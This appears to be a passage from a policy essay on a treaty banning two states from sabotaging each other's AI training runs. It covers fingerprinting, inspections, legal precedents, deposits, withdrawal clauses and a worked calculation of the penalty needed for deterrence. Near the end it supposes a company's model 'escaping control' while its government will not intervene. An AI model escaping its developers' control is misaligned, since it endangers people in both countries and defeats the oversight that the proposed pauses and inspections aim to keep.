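B cannot enforce anything until it knows that the problem with its run was not just a hardware fault. To help establish this, B can deposit a digital fingerprint of each dataset and saved copy with a neutral body. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The neutral body never sees the weights, but B can later prove that somebody altered them. The method cannot detect data that A corrupted before B took the fingerprint, and it does not identify who altered the files.

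Inspectors can examine the machines, but states dislike letting them in. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed any member to demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. The convention lets the host cover sensitive equipment. Covering equipment would not be enough at a data centre, because the records an inspector needs may reveal how the company trains its models. The company could let inspectors run agreed checks on its computers and take away only the results.

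B's best evidence may come from a spy or an intercepted message. B could rely less on such secret sources if it collected evidence jointly with A. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, more than 300 monitoring stations supply data to all signatories, so a government can cite evidence of an explosion without revealing its own sensors. A and B could install jointly approved recorders on the connections between listed sites and the internet. These might detect an intrusion over the internet but would miss an insider using a portable drive.

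A neutral laboratory can also confirm part of an accusation. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to test the substance. The organisation confirmed Britain's identification, published a summary and gave the details confidentially to its members. It did not say who had made the poison, and Russia continued to deny involvement. An AI panel would probably likewise give B good evidence of what happened to the run but little about who gave the order.

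### When a state ignores the ruling

On March 16, 2022, the International Court of Justice voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine immediately. Such orders are binding, as the Court had held in *LaGrand*. Russia had stayed away from the hearing, and the Kremlin's spokesman rejected the order the next day. The war continues in late 2026. Ukraine could not expect the Security Council to enforce the order, because Russia has a veto.

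Ukraine's case also had a narrow legal basis. It relied on the Genocide Convention because Russia had used false claims of genocide to justify the invasion. In February 2024 the Court decided that it had no power to rule on whether the invasion itself broke that convention. A treaty between A and B could avoid this weakness by giving a tribunal clear authority over sabotage. But clear authority would not have made Russia withdraw, because its government wanted to win the war more than it feared the consequences of disobedience.

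Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine, before the Court ruled. The freeze did not stop the war, but it kept money available for later compensation. The Court's order may have helped Ukraine win support, but it did not persuade governments that backed Russia or stayed neutral to change sides. If A thinks B's model threatens its survival, B should expect that sanctions and court orders won't stop A, just as they did not stop Russia.

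### What could make A comply

Under reciprocity, if state A sabotages a listed site in state B, B may withdraw protection from a comparable site in A. This needs no court, and it works as long as both states have projects they want to keep. It works badly if A is far behind and has little to lose. A mistaken accusation could also end the treaty.

Regular inspections make secret preparation harder and may calm A's fears about the run. But B has to trust the inspectors not to steal its methods, and A still has to trust that B has no second site.

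**Deposits.** A judgment is easier to enforce if the money is already in a neutral bank. When Iran and the United States settled the hostage crisis in 1981, they set aside $1 billion of Iran's money in the Netherlands to pay American claimants. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. A joint tribunal awarded the claimants more than $2 billion, and most of them got paid. Iran stopped refilling the account properly in 1992, and the tribunal found it in breach in 2000. A deposit therefore guarantees payment only up to the amount already in it. A and B could also build a shared data centre in a neutral country and let the injured state take over the other's half. The centre would have to be valuable enough for losing half of it to matter, and sharing it might leak technology.

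Allies can add to the pressure of sanctions by refusing chips, loans or computing time. But a state can threaten to withhold only what it still supplies. The United States already denies China its best chips to compete, so it has less left to withhold if China breaks an agreement. Sanctions also hurt companies in the countries that impose them, and support for sanctions tends to weaken over time.

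A powerful state can also leave a treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member must give three months' notice before withdrawing. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 2003 claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 without using the treaty's withdrawal clause.

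For A and B, the notice period should be longer than a training run, perhaps a year, so that A could not leave on day 60 and lawfully sabotage the run on day 100. The treaty should also keep the deposit locked until the tribunal has decided every claim about earlier acts. Both clauses make leaving less attractive, though neither can stop a state that is willing to break the treaty openly.

### How large a penalty must be

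A calculation with invented numbers shows how these tools work together. Suppose delaying B's model is worth $10 billion to A, sabotage has a 60 percent chance of working, and the operation costs $0.5 billion. A's expected profit before any penalty is 0.6 × $10 billion − $0.5 billion, or $5.5 billion. Sabotage becomes unprofitable when the penalty, multiplied by the chance that A is caught and actually pays it, exceeds $5.5 billion.

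| Chance that A pays | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | $55 billion |
| 25 percent | $22 billion |
| 50 percent | $11 billion |
| 100 percent | $5.5 billion |

If B notices the sabotage 80 percent of the time, proves A's responsibility in half of those cases and collects in half of the cases it proves, A would have only a 20 percent chance of paying, and the penalty must exceed $27.5 billion. A deposit large enough to guarantee collection would raise that chance to 40 percent and halve the required penalty to $13.75 billion.

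B can achieve more by making sabotage less attractive. If B keeps clean copies offline and A's chance of success falls to 20 percent, A's expected profit drops to $1.5 billion. A penalty above $7.5 billion is then enough to deter A, even if the chance that A has to pay it stays at 20 percent. If B instead gives assurances that reduce the value of the delay to $4 billion, the penalty must exceed $9.5 billion.

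Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence. Suppose A has a 5 percent chance of having to pay even if it is innocent. Sabotage then raises A's risk from 5 to 20 percent. Only that 15-point increase deters A, so the penalty has to exceed about $37 billion. Lower standards of proof may therefore deter less than they seem to if they also penalize more innocent states.

The model omits retaliation, war, harm to other countries and A's reputation in later deals. It also treats a government as a cautious investor, although the officials who order an operation seldom pay the penalty themselves and may hardly care about one that is five years away. A also has to guess every number. Above all, the model fails when A fears for its survival. If stopping the rival's AI system is worth $1 trillion to A, and there is a 20 percent chance that A would have to pay, the penalty would have to be almost $3 trillion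 to deter it, which no treaty could collect.

### Whether a ban would protect a reckless project

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction see the threat of sabotage as a check on dangerous projects, which a ban would remove. Suppose a company in B ignores warnings that its model is escaping control, and B's government will not intervene because it wants to get the model first. A would have promised not to interfere with the site, so the treaty would protect the project even if the model went on to cause deaths in both countries.

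One reply is that sabotage is a poor safety measure. If A corrupts the data, B still gets a powerful model, but one that behaves less predictably. If A destroys the training run, a frightened company may restart from an old copy and skip its tests to make up time. A may also have misjudged the danger, since it sees only part of what the company's engineers see. These points count heavily against secretly corrupting data, but less against a clean shutdown of a system that has plainly escaped.

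A better reply is to make B's protection conditional. The treaty could protect a listed site only while B announced large runs, kept its safety systems working and admitted the panel after a serious alarm. If the panel found that a run had crossed an agreed limit, it could order a pause. If B refused to pause, the site would lose its protection under the treaty, though the ordinary ban on force would still apply. A could then ask for sanctions, withhold chips or seek the panel's approval for a limited shutdown.

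This answers the objection only if B accepts inspection and the panel can act within days. A promise not to sabotage, with no duties for the project it protects, would shield a reckless developer, and A would be unwise to sign it. Even without such duties, both governments could immediately accept a ban on attacking each other's safety systems, because disabling those systems makes a reckless project more dangerous.
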